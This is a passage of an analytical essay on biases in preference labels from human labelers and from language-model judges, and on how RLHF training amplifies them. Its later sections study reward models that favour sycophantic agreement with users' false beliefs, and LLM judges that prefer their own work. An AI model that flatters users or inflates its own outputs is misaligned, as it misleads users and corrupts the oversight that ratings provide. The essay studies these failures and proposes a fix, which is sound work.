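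Compression hurts high-quality answers that are hard to check. For each additional point of quality, Alice's rating rises by 0.64 points for the answer with broad claims and 0.94 for the one with figures. If both deserve a 65, she rates them 64.7 and 66.2, so the answer with figures wins. The ratings are equal at a quality of about 60, and below that the answer with broad claims wins, so being hard to check would help roughly 90% of answers.

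All this follows from the formula, and there are good reasons to doubt that the formula describes labelers. Alice's dislike of underrating may come largely from sympathy, which a labeler has little reason to feel for a language model. Without that dislike, both markups vanish and only compression remains. Among answers that are hard to check, compression would help the weak ones and hurt the strong ones. In Kusterer and Sliwka's MTurk experiment, raters did have someone to sympathize with, and even they were not clearly less lenient when they had better information.

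Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, suggest that vague answers might do well simply because they are harder to prove false. In their study, people comparing specific answers with vaguer rewrites chose the vague version much less often than reward models did, so human labelers may not be the main source of any preference for vague answers.

### Extreme scores, ties and "slightly better"

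Crowd workers avoid extreme scores even when they will never meet the person they are rating. Workers on Lancers were reluctant to give a 1 or a 5, and became more so when they rated five qualities of a text, such as coherence and readability, at once instead of one at a time. The variance of a worker's ratings across texts fell from 0.95 to 0.74 for restaurant reviews and from 1.02 to 0.91 for profiles. Average ratings hardly changed, so rating five qualities at once compressed the ratings without making them more lenient.

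Lower effort might explain the smaller variance, but fear of a colleague's reaction can't. Workers earned 2 cents for rating one quality and 5 cents for rating all five, or half as much per judgment. Ito and Kashima attribute the change partly to the halo effect, because each worker's ratings of the same text also became more alike. As on MTurk, the smaller variance could mean less noise instead of a lower slope.

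In comparisons, the nearest equivalent of a middle score is a tie. Arena voters declared a tie in 18.7% of votes. That doesn't show they were reluctant to choose, because some answers are equally good, such as when two models both give the right year for a battle. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), a language model graded the questions in 3,000 Arena votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

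Some developers forbid ties to make labelers look harder. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) did this for an earlier Nvidia dataset. Labelers had to say that one answer was slightly better, better or much better, unless neither was valid. Ties still arose because labelers disagreed. After the three labels for each pair were averaged and rounded, 22% of pairs were tied and another 33% had one answer only slightly better, so more than half had no clear winner.

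Labelers also chose the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. A bias toward the second answer survives a comparison because it favors only one of the two. But the second answers had also received higher helpfulness scores, perhaps because stronger models had written more of them. Randomizing the order of answers within each pair would cancel any such bias on average.

Labelers judge much more firmly in some datasets than in others. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the labels, which run from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better). ShareGPT and WildChat are collections of real conversations with chatbots.

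| Labels | Company managing labelers | Prompts from | Labels peak near | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Even | 1.72 |
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better", either way | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science and math | Scale AI | WildChat | "Better", either way | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | "Better", either way | 1.92 |
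| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Even | 1.70 |

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the multilingual labels are so hedged. Scale AI may train its labelers, openly or not, to judge more firmly, and the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less. Neither explanation fits every row, because Scale AI also managed the earlier dataset, whose labels were hedged, and the code prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or code may make differences in quality easier to see. We can't tell which labels are too compressed without knowing how much the answers really differed.

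Cleaning the data can make labelers appear to agree more than they did. In the earlier dataset, three to five people judged most pairs, and their agreement was 0.49 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. The developers then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.84. Dropping pairs judged to be even raised it to 0.88. Keeping only the most similar labels removes careless ones, but it would also remove the label of someone like Gita, who noticed a legal error that most of the others had missed.

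### Scoring answers and comparing them

Labelers who have scored two answers can still add information by comparing them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labelers first scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The two kinds of judgment agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. Yet among pairs with equal scores, Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of cases.

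A five-point scale hides these smaller differences, much as rounding to the nearest ten gave Ben, Carla and Dev the same 50. Comparisons recover them and so reduce the information lost when a labeler bunches scores.

The agreement was probably so high because labelers scored and compared the same two answers in one sitting. Scores can be quite different when people rate one answer at a time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared such scores with scores for both answers side by side, on a scale from 1 to 7. The two methods disagreed about which answer was better in 58% of 500 comparisons. Random choices between two options would disagree half the time, so many of these mismatches presumably involved equal scores under one of the methods.

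The researchers believe that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together than when they see one. If they are right, a comparison not only removes the labeler's constant but may also change how much weight the labeler gives to accuracy, tone or length, and therefore the slope and the liking. For example, a labeler may not notice that an answer is brief until a longer one appears next to it.

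### Do labelers prefer agreement, length and confidence?

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that labelers tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. This finding is hard to interpret by itself, because users are often right, and an answer that agrees with a correct user is usually better.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to isolate people's preference for agreement. They took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical work, and had a language model rewrite the answers to be more flattering and agreeable without changing anything else. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. The study also tested padding, lists, jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions on average, with a correlation of −0.12.

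That is evidence against a strong general taste for flattery, but the judges were reading replies to someone else's opinion, and a user who is told that their own opinion is right could react differently. The judges also had to justify their choices in writing, which may have made them notice empty praise. The rewrites mostly added praise and enthusiasm, so the experiment is weaker evidence about answers that accept a false claim without comment.

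Labels from ordinary use show stronger tastes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used a neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers in seven datasets, then estimated how each difference was related to an answer's chance of winning. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers and held length constant. Some of their results are:

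| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
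| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |

Sounding confident helps a response win in some settings and hurts it in others. PRISM's labelers were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and there they preferred balance to certainty. The crowd workers who labeled HH-RLHF, an early dataset, marked down responses that expressed uncertainty. But the uncertainty feature also includes responses that dodge the question, which labelers should mark down if a direct answer was possible.

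The Community Alignment result comes closest to a dislike of bad news. On Reddit, by contrast, answers that took a critical stance did better. This may be because most people who vote on a Reddit reply did not ask the question, so the criticism isn't aimed at them, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. Arena users, who write their own prompts, also voted heavily against refusals, while HH-RLHF's labelers preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests.

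It is harder to judge whether the preference for longer answers is a distortion. Movva and colleagues treat this preference as well known and remove it before measuring anything else. But a longer answer may win because it covers more, and people disliked exaggerated features in the controlled pairs, which gives no reason to think they enjoy padding for its own sake.

Formatting has the most consistent effect. In a sample of training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, the answer with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with more jargon won 54.4%. If the answers were otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry formula would make a list worth about 0.64 points and jargon about 0.18. Both are less than the 1 point in the opening example, though a list could still outweigh a modest difference in quality. The dataset combines human labels with labels from language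 models, so these figures don't reflect human judgments alone.

### A favorite or a taste?

A manager who plays favorites rates particular employees too highly, while a labeler who likes lists would favor an answer with a list, whichever model wrote it. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence voters' choices unless they recognize the model by its style.

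Labelers' taste for certain styles is easier to correct than supervisors' favoritism toward certain employees. A firm seldom knows whom its supervisors like, but a developer can count headings or words and subtract their average effect. Similarly, in Prendergast and Topel's model, a supervisor's preference did damage only when it was unpredictable.

Labelers' tastes also differ, and subtracting an average doesn't remove the differences. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of labelers prefer paragraphs to lists, against the majority. Divided tastes can look like carelessness. Suppose every labeler has a slope of 1, and one answer is better by 1 point but has a feature that adds 2 points for half the labelers and subtracts 2 for the other half. The better answer wins 95% of the time with the first group and 27% with the second, or 61% overall. If tastes didn't differ,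 halving everyone's slope would give almost the same result, 62%.

Whether a labeler's taste counts as a bias depends on what the developer wants. Everyone agrees that a manager's liking for an employee is not part of the employee's performance. But headings can make an answer easier to use, and a developer who wants answers that people enjoy reading should count them as part of quality. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward learned from comparisons is supposed to reflect what people prefer, so a consistent tilt in it reflects those preferences and is not necessarily a malfunction. They count agreement with a user as a failure only when the user's belief is false.

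The comparison with favoritism holds best when evaluators reward agreement. Dev can't become Ben, but he can adopt the manager's opinions, as the workers in Robin and colleagues' experiment did, and an answer can express the user's. In both cases the evaluator rewards a feature that anyone can imitate without doing better work. Liking for a particular model would be closer to ordinary favoritism. It could still affect thumbs-up clicks in an app where users know which assistant they are rating, but blind comparisons can't detect it.

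## Do language models used as raters show the same biases?

Many preference labels now come from language models instead of people. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use models to rate and compare answers and to supply the reward signal for preference training. A model doesn't have to face the employee it rates or work with them afterward, so if its ratings are still too high or too close together, fear of conflict can't be the direct cause.

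### Chief executives and job applicants

Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the 2024 performance of every chief executive in the S&P 500. The prompt contained only the executive's name, the company and a five-point scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". About 60% of the executives got the middle grade, and almost none got the lowest. The average rating was 3.4, close to the 3.5 at the Scandinavian firm.

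Since "outstanding" has no objective definition, Rilke and Sliwka also tried a scale on which a 1 meant the worst 20% of S&P 500 chief executives and a 5 the best 20%. GPT-5-mini gave a 1 to only one executive (0.2%) and a 2 to 3.4%. The average rating rose to 3.6, although it would have been 3 if a fifth of the executives had received each grade.

A rater who knows little about most of the executives should, like Alice, seldom put anyone in the bottom fifth, but should seldom put anyone in the top fifth either. Lack of information may therefore justify the bunching. It doesn't justify the leniency, because such a rater's scores would average about 3. Selection doesn't justify it either, because the scale compares the executives only with one another.

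Like human raters, GPT-5-mini spread its ratings more when it rated several people at once. In groups of five, it put four executives (0.8%) in the bottom fifth. The average still rose by another 0.1 to 0.2 points, because the extra spread came mostly from top ratings.

In a second study, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write 540 short applications for three entry-level jobs. Each application was meant to fall in a given fifth of the quality range. A separate instance of the model then rated the applications without being given these targets. On the scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it mostly gave a 2 or a 3 to applications meant for the bottom fifth, but it rated strong applications more accurately. In the table, a middling application is one that deserves a 3.

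| Scale | Average error, rated alone | Average error, in groups of five | Middling application, rated alone | Middling application, in groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfactory" to "outstanding" | 0.75 | 0.51 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Fifths | 0.68 | 0.53 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Joint rating made the model less lenient when it rated applications but more lenient when it rated executives. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that comparison corrects whichever bias is initially stronger. The studies also differed in that the model had the full text of all five applications, so a weak one would stand out, whereas a list of five names adds no information about an unfamiliar executive.

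The true quality of the applications is also less certain than the table implies, because the table shows only the quality GPT-5-mini was meant to produce. If GPT-5-mini can't write a truly bad application, some of the ratings that seem lenient are accurate.

### The MTurk workers, rated again

Rilke and Sliwka's third study had a real measure of performance. GPT-5-mini rated 260 of the MTurk workers from Kusterer and Sliwka's transcription experiment, using the same single page of work and the same instructions as the human raters. It rated each worker twice, once with and once without the statement that the worker's bonus would rise with the rating.

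For a given page of work, human raters added 9.7 points when a bonus was at stake. The model added none. Its ratings almost exactly followed a simple formula:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

The prompt included the workers' average performance, 42.5%, and 20.2 is 42.5 × (1 − 0.525). This is Alice's best estimate without any markup. A worker who got 30% of the page right received a rating of about 36, which is 52.5% of the way from the average to the observed score.

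On average, people gave the page nearly the same weight as the model did (0.57), but individuals differed widely. The page and the bonus together accounted for 27% of the variation in human ratings and 99% of the variation in the model's. When the page matched a worker's overall performance, human ratings were off by about 13 points without a bonus and 17 with one, while the model's were off by 4 or 5.

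This success depended on the scale. When GPT-5-mini rated the same workers from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it gave 56.5% of them the middle grade. When it sorted them into fifths, the bunching in the middle and the leniency disappeared, even though it rated each worker separately. It had the same information both times, so the vague scale must have caused the bunching.

The bonus result is narrow because the instructions said that ratings should reflect the percentage of images the worker had typed correctly. This makes the task arithmetic and leaves little room for generosity. Rilke and Sliwka did not test whether the model would inflate a vaguer rating, such as one for teamwork, if someone's pay depended on it.

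### Models that grade harshly

Language models used as raters can be more severe than people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from four companies score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and the main analyses before collecting the data. Eleven of the models gave lower scores on average than the human graders had, by as much as 189 points, and the twelfth gave scores 30 points higher.

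The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, where graders may be generous. But eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays graded by trained raters, and all eleven were more severe than those raters too. Their scores averaged 12 to 31% of the scale below the raters' scores, whereas two trained raters differed from each other by only about 1%. The table shows six of the models.

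| Model | Gap from human scores, Portuguese essays (points) | Correlation with human scores, Portuguese essays | Gap from human scores, English essays (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18 |

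A model's severity can change with the task. Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were at opposite extremes on the Portuguese essays but almost equally severe on the English ones. Severity can also change with an update. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differed by 133 points in their scores for the same essays. A developer who made this update halfway through scoring a dataset would make the second half look much worse than the first.

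Small changes to the prompt can alter scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), replacing the digits 1 to 5 with letter grades changed 18 to 20% of the scores from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Adding a sample answer with a score of 5 changed about 45%.

### Why correlations hide severity

Researchers usually check a model rater by correlating its scores with human scores. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and rank correlation depends only on their order. Adding 15 points to every rating, or shrinking every gap between ratings by the same proportion, changes neither measure.

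This is why all 12 models in Sunkavalli's study look about equally good by this measure, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, even though its scores were 147 points too low.

Severity matters when people use the scores themselves rather than just the ranking. With a pass mark of 600 and the human scores taken as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Sunkavalli then estimated the model's average error from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it from the model's scores. Wrongful failures fell to 10% of all essays, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed. Having the same model score an essay several times doesn't help much, because it makes the scores more consistent without removing the bias.

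### What a Rasch model estimates

The facets model, which can correct for strict and lenient human raters, can also measure the severity of a model. Its full name is the many-facet Rasch model. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this version:

log(P(score c + 1) ÷ P(score c)) = quality − severity − criterion − threshold

P(score c) is the chance that a rater gives the score c. The criterion term is higher for qualities on which good scores are harder to get, and the threshold is higher for steps that raters rarely take, perhaps from 4 to 5. When the right-hand side is 0, two neighboring scores are equally likely. If the rater were more severe by 1, they would give the higher score 27% of the time when choosing between those two. This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, with quality and severity in place of two answers'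 scores.

As with a reward model, fitting finds the values that make the observed judgments most probable. In Sunkavalli's study, the most severe and most lenient models were 2.72 apart on this scale. If Llama 3.3 were equally likely to give an essay either of two neighboring scores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would choose the higher one about 6% of the time.

A Rasch model measures severity only relative to other raters, so the researcher has to choose a zero point. Sunkavalli set it at the human scores. Without a fixed zero, leniency shared equally by all raters would raise the estimated quality of the work. And because each rater gets a single severity number, the model can't represent a rater who overrates weak work and underrates strong work.

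Cong and colleagues used the model to find out where raters have difficulty. They fitted it once to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and once to the ratings of 17 small open language models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. The researchers then measured how far each summary's ratings strayed from the fitted model's predictions. The deviations of people and language models correlated at only 0.09, so the two groups had trouble with different cases. The language models' ratings strayed most on faithfulness to the article, and people's on coherence.

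With only the larger models and the expert human raters included, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for difficulty. A model can therefore agree fairly well with experts overall and still be unreliable on cases that people find easy.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

On average, Sunkavalli's models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above their human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. The models compressed scores less severely than these gaps suggest. Essays with the highest human scores include some that a grader happened to overrate, so even a perfect second grader would score them lower on average.

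The English essays allow a better test, because two people had graded each one. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first person's score and compared the models' scores with the second person's, whose errors had no influence on the sorting. Two of the four sets of essays showed clear compression, a third showed none, and the fourth showed the reverse.

Stronger evidence comes from medicine. In the clock drawing test, patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a low score can indicate cognitive impairment. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave several models 597 drawings that people had scored from 0 to 5. GPT-5 was the most accurate, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 they had scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet compressed their scores toward the middle even more.

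Errors at the ends of a scale can only go toward the middle, so any inaccurate rater will show some centrality. An image model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human scores erred toward the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5.

GPT-5 probably couldn't distinguish drawings that deserved a 4 from those that deserved a 5, since it gave a 5 to 26 of the former and only 22 of the latter. Zhang and colleagues cite these numbers as evidence that it was reluctant to use extreme scores, but a reluctant rater who could tell the two groups apart would still give more 5s to the better drawings. Reluctance is more plausible at the bottom of the scale. There GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to only 2 of those that deserved a 1, so it could tell them apart but used the lowest score too rarely.

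Clearer standards improved accuracy more on the best drawings than on the worst. With 30 scored examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 52% of the best drawings correctly, up from 22%, and 41% of the worst, up from 35%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the medical language from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%.

### Do models favor their own work?

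For a model rater, favoritism would mean rating its own answers, or those of related models, higher than equally good answers from others. Researchers call this self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in OpenAI's GPT models and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT and Claude models also gave higher scores to other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral models did not, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

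As with well-liked employees, it is hard to rule out that a model prefers its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answer to a much weaker model's every time and be right. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using problems with checkable answers and counting how often a model prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a 2025 study that used such problems to separate harmful self-preference from real quality.

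Another approach is to have models from two families score the same work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) did this with explanations of how parts of a neural network function:

| Measure | Rater | GPT-5.4's work | Gemini's work | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of description | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Quality of description | Gemini 3.1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
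| Task accuracy | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Task accuracy | Gemini 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

Gemini was the more lenient rater of descriptions, but that doesn't affect its lead. Both raters judged work of the same quality, so if they favored their own families, Gemini's lead should be larger when Gemini does the rating. It was larger for task accuracy but slightly smaller for descriptions, so these results don't show a consistent bias.

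Recent evidence is mixed on how common self-preference is. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. More capable models were no less biased, and sometimes more so, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models only slightly favored stories written by models from their own family.

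Self-preference seems to depend partly on whether a model identifies the work as its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to guess which answers they had written, and self-preference was stronger for the answers they recognized as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that style couldn't reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the selections had no labels. Labeling selections as the rater's own raised their scores, and labeling them as another's lowered them, whether or not the label was true.

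Hiding the source should therefore reduce this bias, but a model may also prefer its own work because the same taste shaped both the work and the rating. This would do the most harm on tasks that models do worse than people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart that a human designer kept simple. If a model includes that much detail because it mistakes detail for quality, it will probably rate the cluttered chart higher even without knowing who made it.

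### Which human causes remain?

Concern for the worker's pay, one cause of leniency in people, had no effect on GPT-5-mini in the transcription task. Fear of conflict, another cause, was absent from all these studies because no model had to deal with the person it rated. GPT-5-mini's ratings of chief executives still looked much like a manager's, so neither motive is necessary to produce this pattern.

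Vague standards are the best-supported cause that people and models share. They explain why ratings bunch in the middle but not why ratings are too high. Rilke and Sliwka conjecture that models learn leniency from their training text, because people tend to write politely about leaders and employees and avoid harsh judgments. A model could then imitate the ratings of managers who fear conflict, even though it faces no conflict itself. Zhang and colleagues similarly hypothesize that preference training passes on human labelers' reluctance to use extreme scores, which would compress the models' ratings.

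Neither paper tested its explanation, and the severe essay scores cast doubt on the first explanation. If models had learned to be polite in general, they should have been lenient toward students too, unless people write more harshly about essays than about executives. Researchers could test both explanations by having a model rate the same work before and after preference training. Leniency learned from ordinary text should appear before that training, while compression learned from labelers should appear only afterward.

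## What does a model learn from biased labels?

Training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong bias in the model's answers. In the optimal-policy formula, an answer's new probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward score and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base model. A given gap in scores therefore has a larger effect when β is small.

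Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often, and one is better by 1 point. The table shows the effect of training the model on labels from the labelers in the earlier example.

| Labels from | Better answer's lead in score | Labelers choose it | Policy gives it, β = 0.5 | Policy gives it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate labelers | 1 | 73% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| Lenient labelers | 1 | 73% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
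| Labelers with a slope of 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |
| Labelers who like a feature of the worse answer, worth 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Labelers with both the slope and the liking | −0.5 | 38% | 27% | 0.7% |

With β at 1, the policy would give the better answer exactly as often as the labelers choose it. A lower β exaggerates their preference. At 0.1, compression alone hardly matters, but compression and liking together make the policy give the worse answer almost every time.

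Leniency can also cancel at this step. If every answer to a prompt scores 15 points too high, exp(r/β) is multiplied by the same factor for each answer, and scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes that factor.

Leniency can still do harm if the developer scores answers by the share of users who approve of them. Suppose users approve of 50% of ordinary answers and 73% of answers that are 1 point better, a difference of 0.23. More lenient users might approve of 95% and 98%, a difference of only 0.03. With β at 0.1, the policy would give the better answer 91% of the time in the first case and 57% in the second. When users approve of nearly everything, the approval rate can rise only slightly for better answers, so leniency compresses the differences between scores.

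### Compressed scores

Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, because (r/2) ÷ β equals r ÷ (2β). Compression that affects all scores equally therefore weakens training without changing which answers it favors. If the scores are exact, a developer who notices that the policy has barely moved can restore the original result by doubling the scores or halving β.

Scores are estimated from a limited number of labels, and rescaling magnifies the errors in those estimates too. If 20 labelers compare the two answers, the worse answer wins most of the votes 0.7% of the time when the labelers are accurate and 9% of the time when they have a slope of 0.5. When that happens, doubling the scores also doubles the worse answer's lead. With a slope of 0.5, the developer would need more than three times as many labels to measure the gap with the same relative precision.

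Compression can also differ between topics. If labelers judge code firmly but hedge on prompts in other languages, training with a single β will change the policy more on code. The developer could rescale each prompt's scores to the same spread, but when a prompt has two equally likely answers, this gives a trivial lead of 0.1 points the same weight as a lead of 2. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by subtracting each prompt's average score and leaving the spread unchanged.

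Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy on it. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change which answer is picked, but a bias toward a liked feature still can. If half of the answers flatter the user and every one of those outscores every frank answer, picking the best of four gives the user flattery 94% of the time.

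### A small preference, amplified

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the user, and labelers choose the flattering one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is about 0.5 higher. If the base model gave the two answers equally often and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the trained policy gives the flattering answer exp(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 148, times as often as the frank one. That is over 99% of the time, even though 38% of the labels favored the frank answer.

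The 62% is an assumption, and people in the controlled comparisons described earlier chose sycophantic answers only about half the time. But even if labelers chose flattery just 52.5% of the time, a bias that would be hard to notice in the labels, the same training would produce a policy that flatters 73% of the time.

The result also depends on how often the base model gives the flattering answer. If it does so only 1% of the time, a 0.5-point lead raises that to 60%. If it never does, training can't raise the probability, because the formula multiplies the starting probability, which is zero.

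All these figures are for training that reaches the best balance between score and drift. Real training only approximates this balance, and stopping early produces less amplification.

### How labelers' bias becomes a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues analyze this process for one kind of liking, a preference for answers that endorse a user's false belief. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. Some answers endorse this belief, and others correct it.

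Shapira and colleagues look only at pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction, because comparing two answers of the same kind can't show whether agreement itself earns a higher score. They take the logarithm of the odds that labelers choose the agreeing answer in each pair, then average these values. If labelers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, this average equals the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections.

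Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against corrections and still score lower on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but they score about 0.09 points lower than corrections on average, because an answer that wins only 1% of the time must score 4.6 points below the correction.

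People's choices may also fit no set of scores. Labelers might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then the reward model has to get some of these wrong. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap still favors agreement if

labelers' average tilt > average error ÷ (δ × (1 − δ))

The tilt is the average logarithm from the mixed pairs, and the error is how far the reward model's predicted probabilities are from the real ones. All these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 10%, an average error of 2 percentage points could cancel a tilt of up to 0.22, but not one of 0.5.

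### Which way the policy drifts

The next step is from the scores to the policy. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues show that

change in share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) ÷ average of exp(r/β)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Both it and the average are taken over the base model's answers. (In the paper, β is the inverse of this one, so a larger value means stronger training.)

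In the flattery example, suppose the frank answer scores 0 and the flattering one endorses a false belief. Then exp(r/β) is 148.4 for the flattering half of the answers and 1 for the frank half. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (148.4 − 1), or 36.9, and the average is 74.7. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.49, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 99%.

Weak training shifts the model toward the kind of answer with the higher average reward, but as training gets stronger, the highest-scoring answers matter most and the shift can reverse. In the example with one absurd answer in ten, agreement has the lower average score, so very weak training makes it slightly rarer. But if half of the base model's answers agree and β is 0.1, the trained policy agrees 98% of the time, because training nearly eliminates the absurd answers and favors the plausible ones, which outscore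 the corrections. Strong training can instead favor corrections if a few of them score exceptionally well.

The covariance contains the product of the base model's shares of agreeing and correcting answers. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is almost no amplification when the base model almost always gives the correcting answer, since the share of agreeing answers is then close to zero. This is right for weak training, but with strong training the agreeing share has to be extremely small to stay low. In the earlier example, a share of 1% grew to 60%, while a share of one in 10,000 would grow to only 1.5%.

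### How often do reward models favor agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on factual questions, adding to each a sign that the user was mistaken. The user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128.

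On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so a larger model did not solve the problem.

These gaps predicted the results of best-of-N sampling, in which the researchers had a different model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The researchers also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a policy on a reward, and found more sycophancy afterward.

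The selection test is less demanding than it sounds, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. It shows that the gap carries over to answers from another model, but not that biased labelers caused it.

Alternatively, a small reward model may not have learned whether muscle can turn into fat, and would then sometimes score the wrong answer higher whatever the user believes. Researchers could check this by scoring the same claims after a neutral version of the question. If the wrong claim still scores higher, the user's opinion isn't the reason.

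Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style is another possible cause. Their instructions for the agreeing answers forbade any hint that the user might be wrong, so those answers may have sounded more confident or encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. At least one prompt, a question about the model's favorite color that suggested blue, also contained no false belief.

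Corrections scored higher than agreement on the other 60 to 70% of prompts. On those prompts, training on average scores would push a policy toward the truth, at least while the training is weak.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × log(average exp(r/β) of agreeing answers ÷ average exp(r/β) of corrections)

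If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. In the flattery example, λ is 0.1 × log(148.4), or 0.5, which removes the flattering answer's lead and returns the policy to 50%. In the example with the absurd answers, λ is 0.39. Agreeing answers score lower on average in that example, so a developer who looked only at average scores would have seen no need for a penalty.

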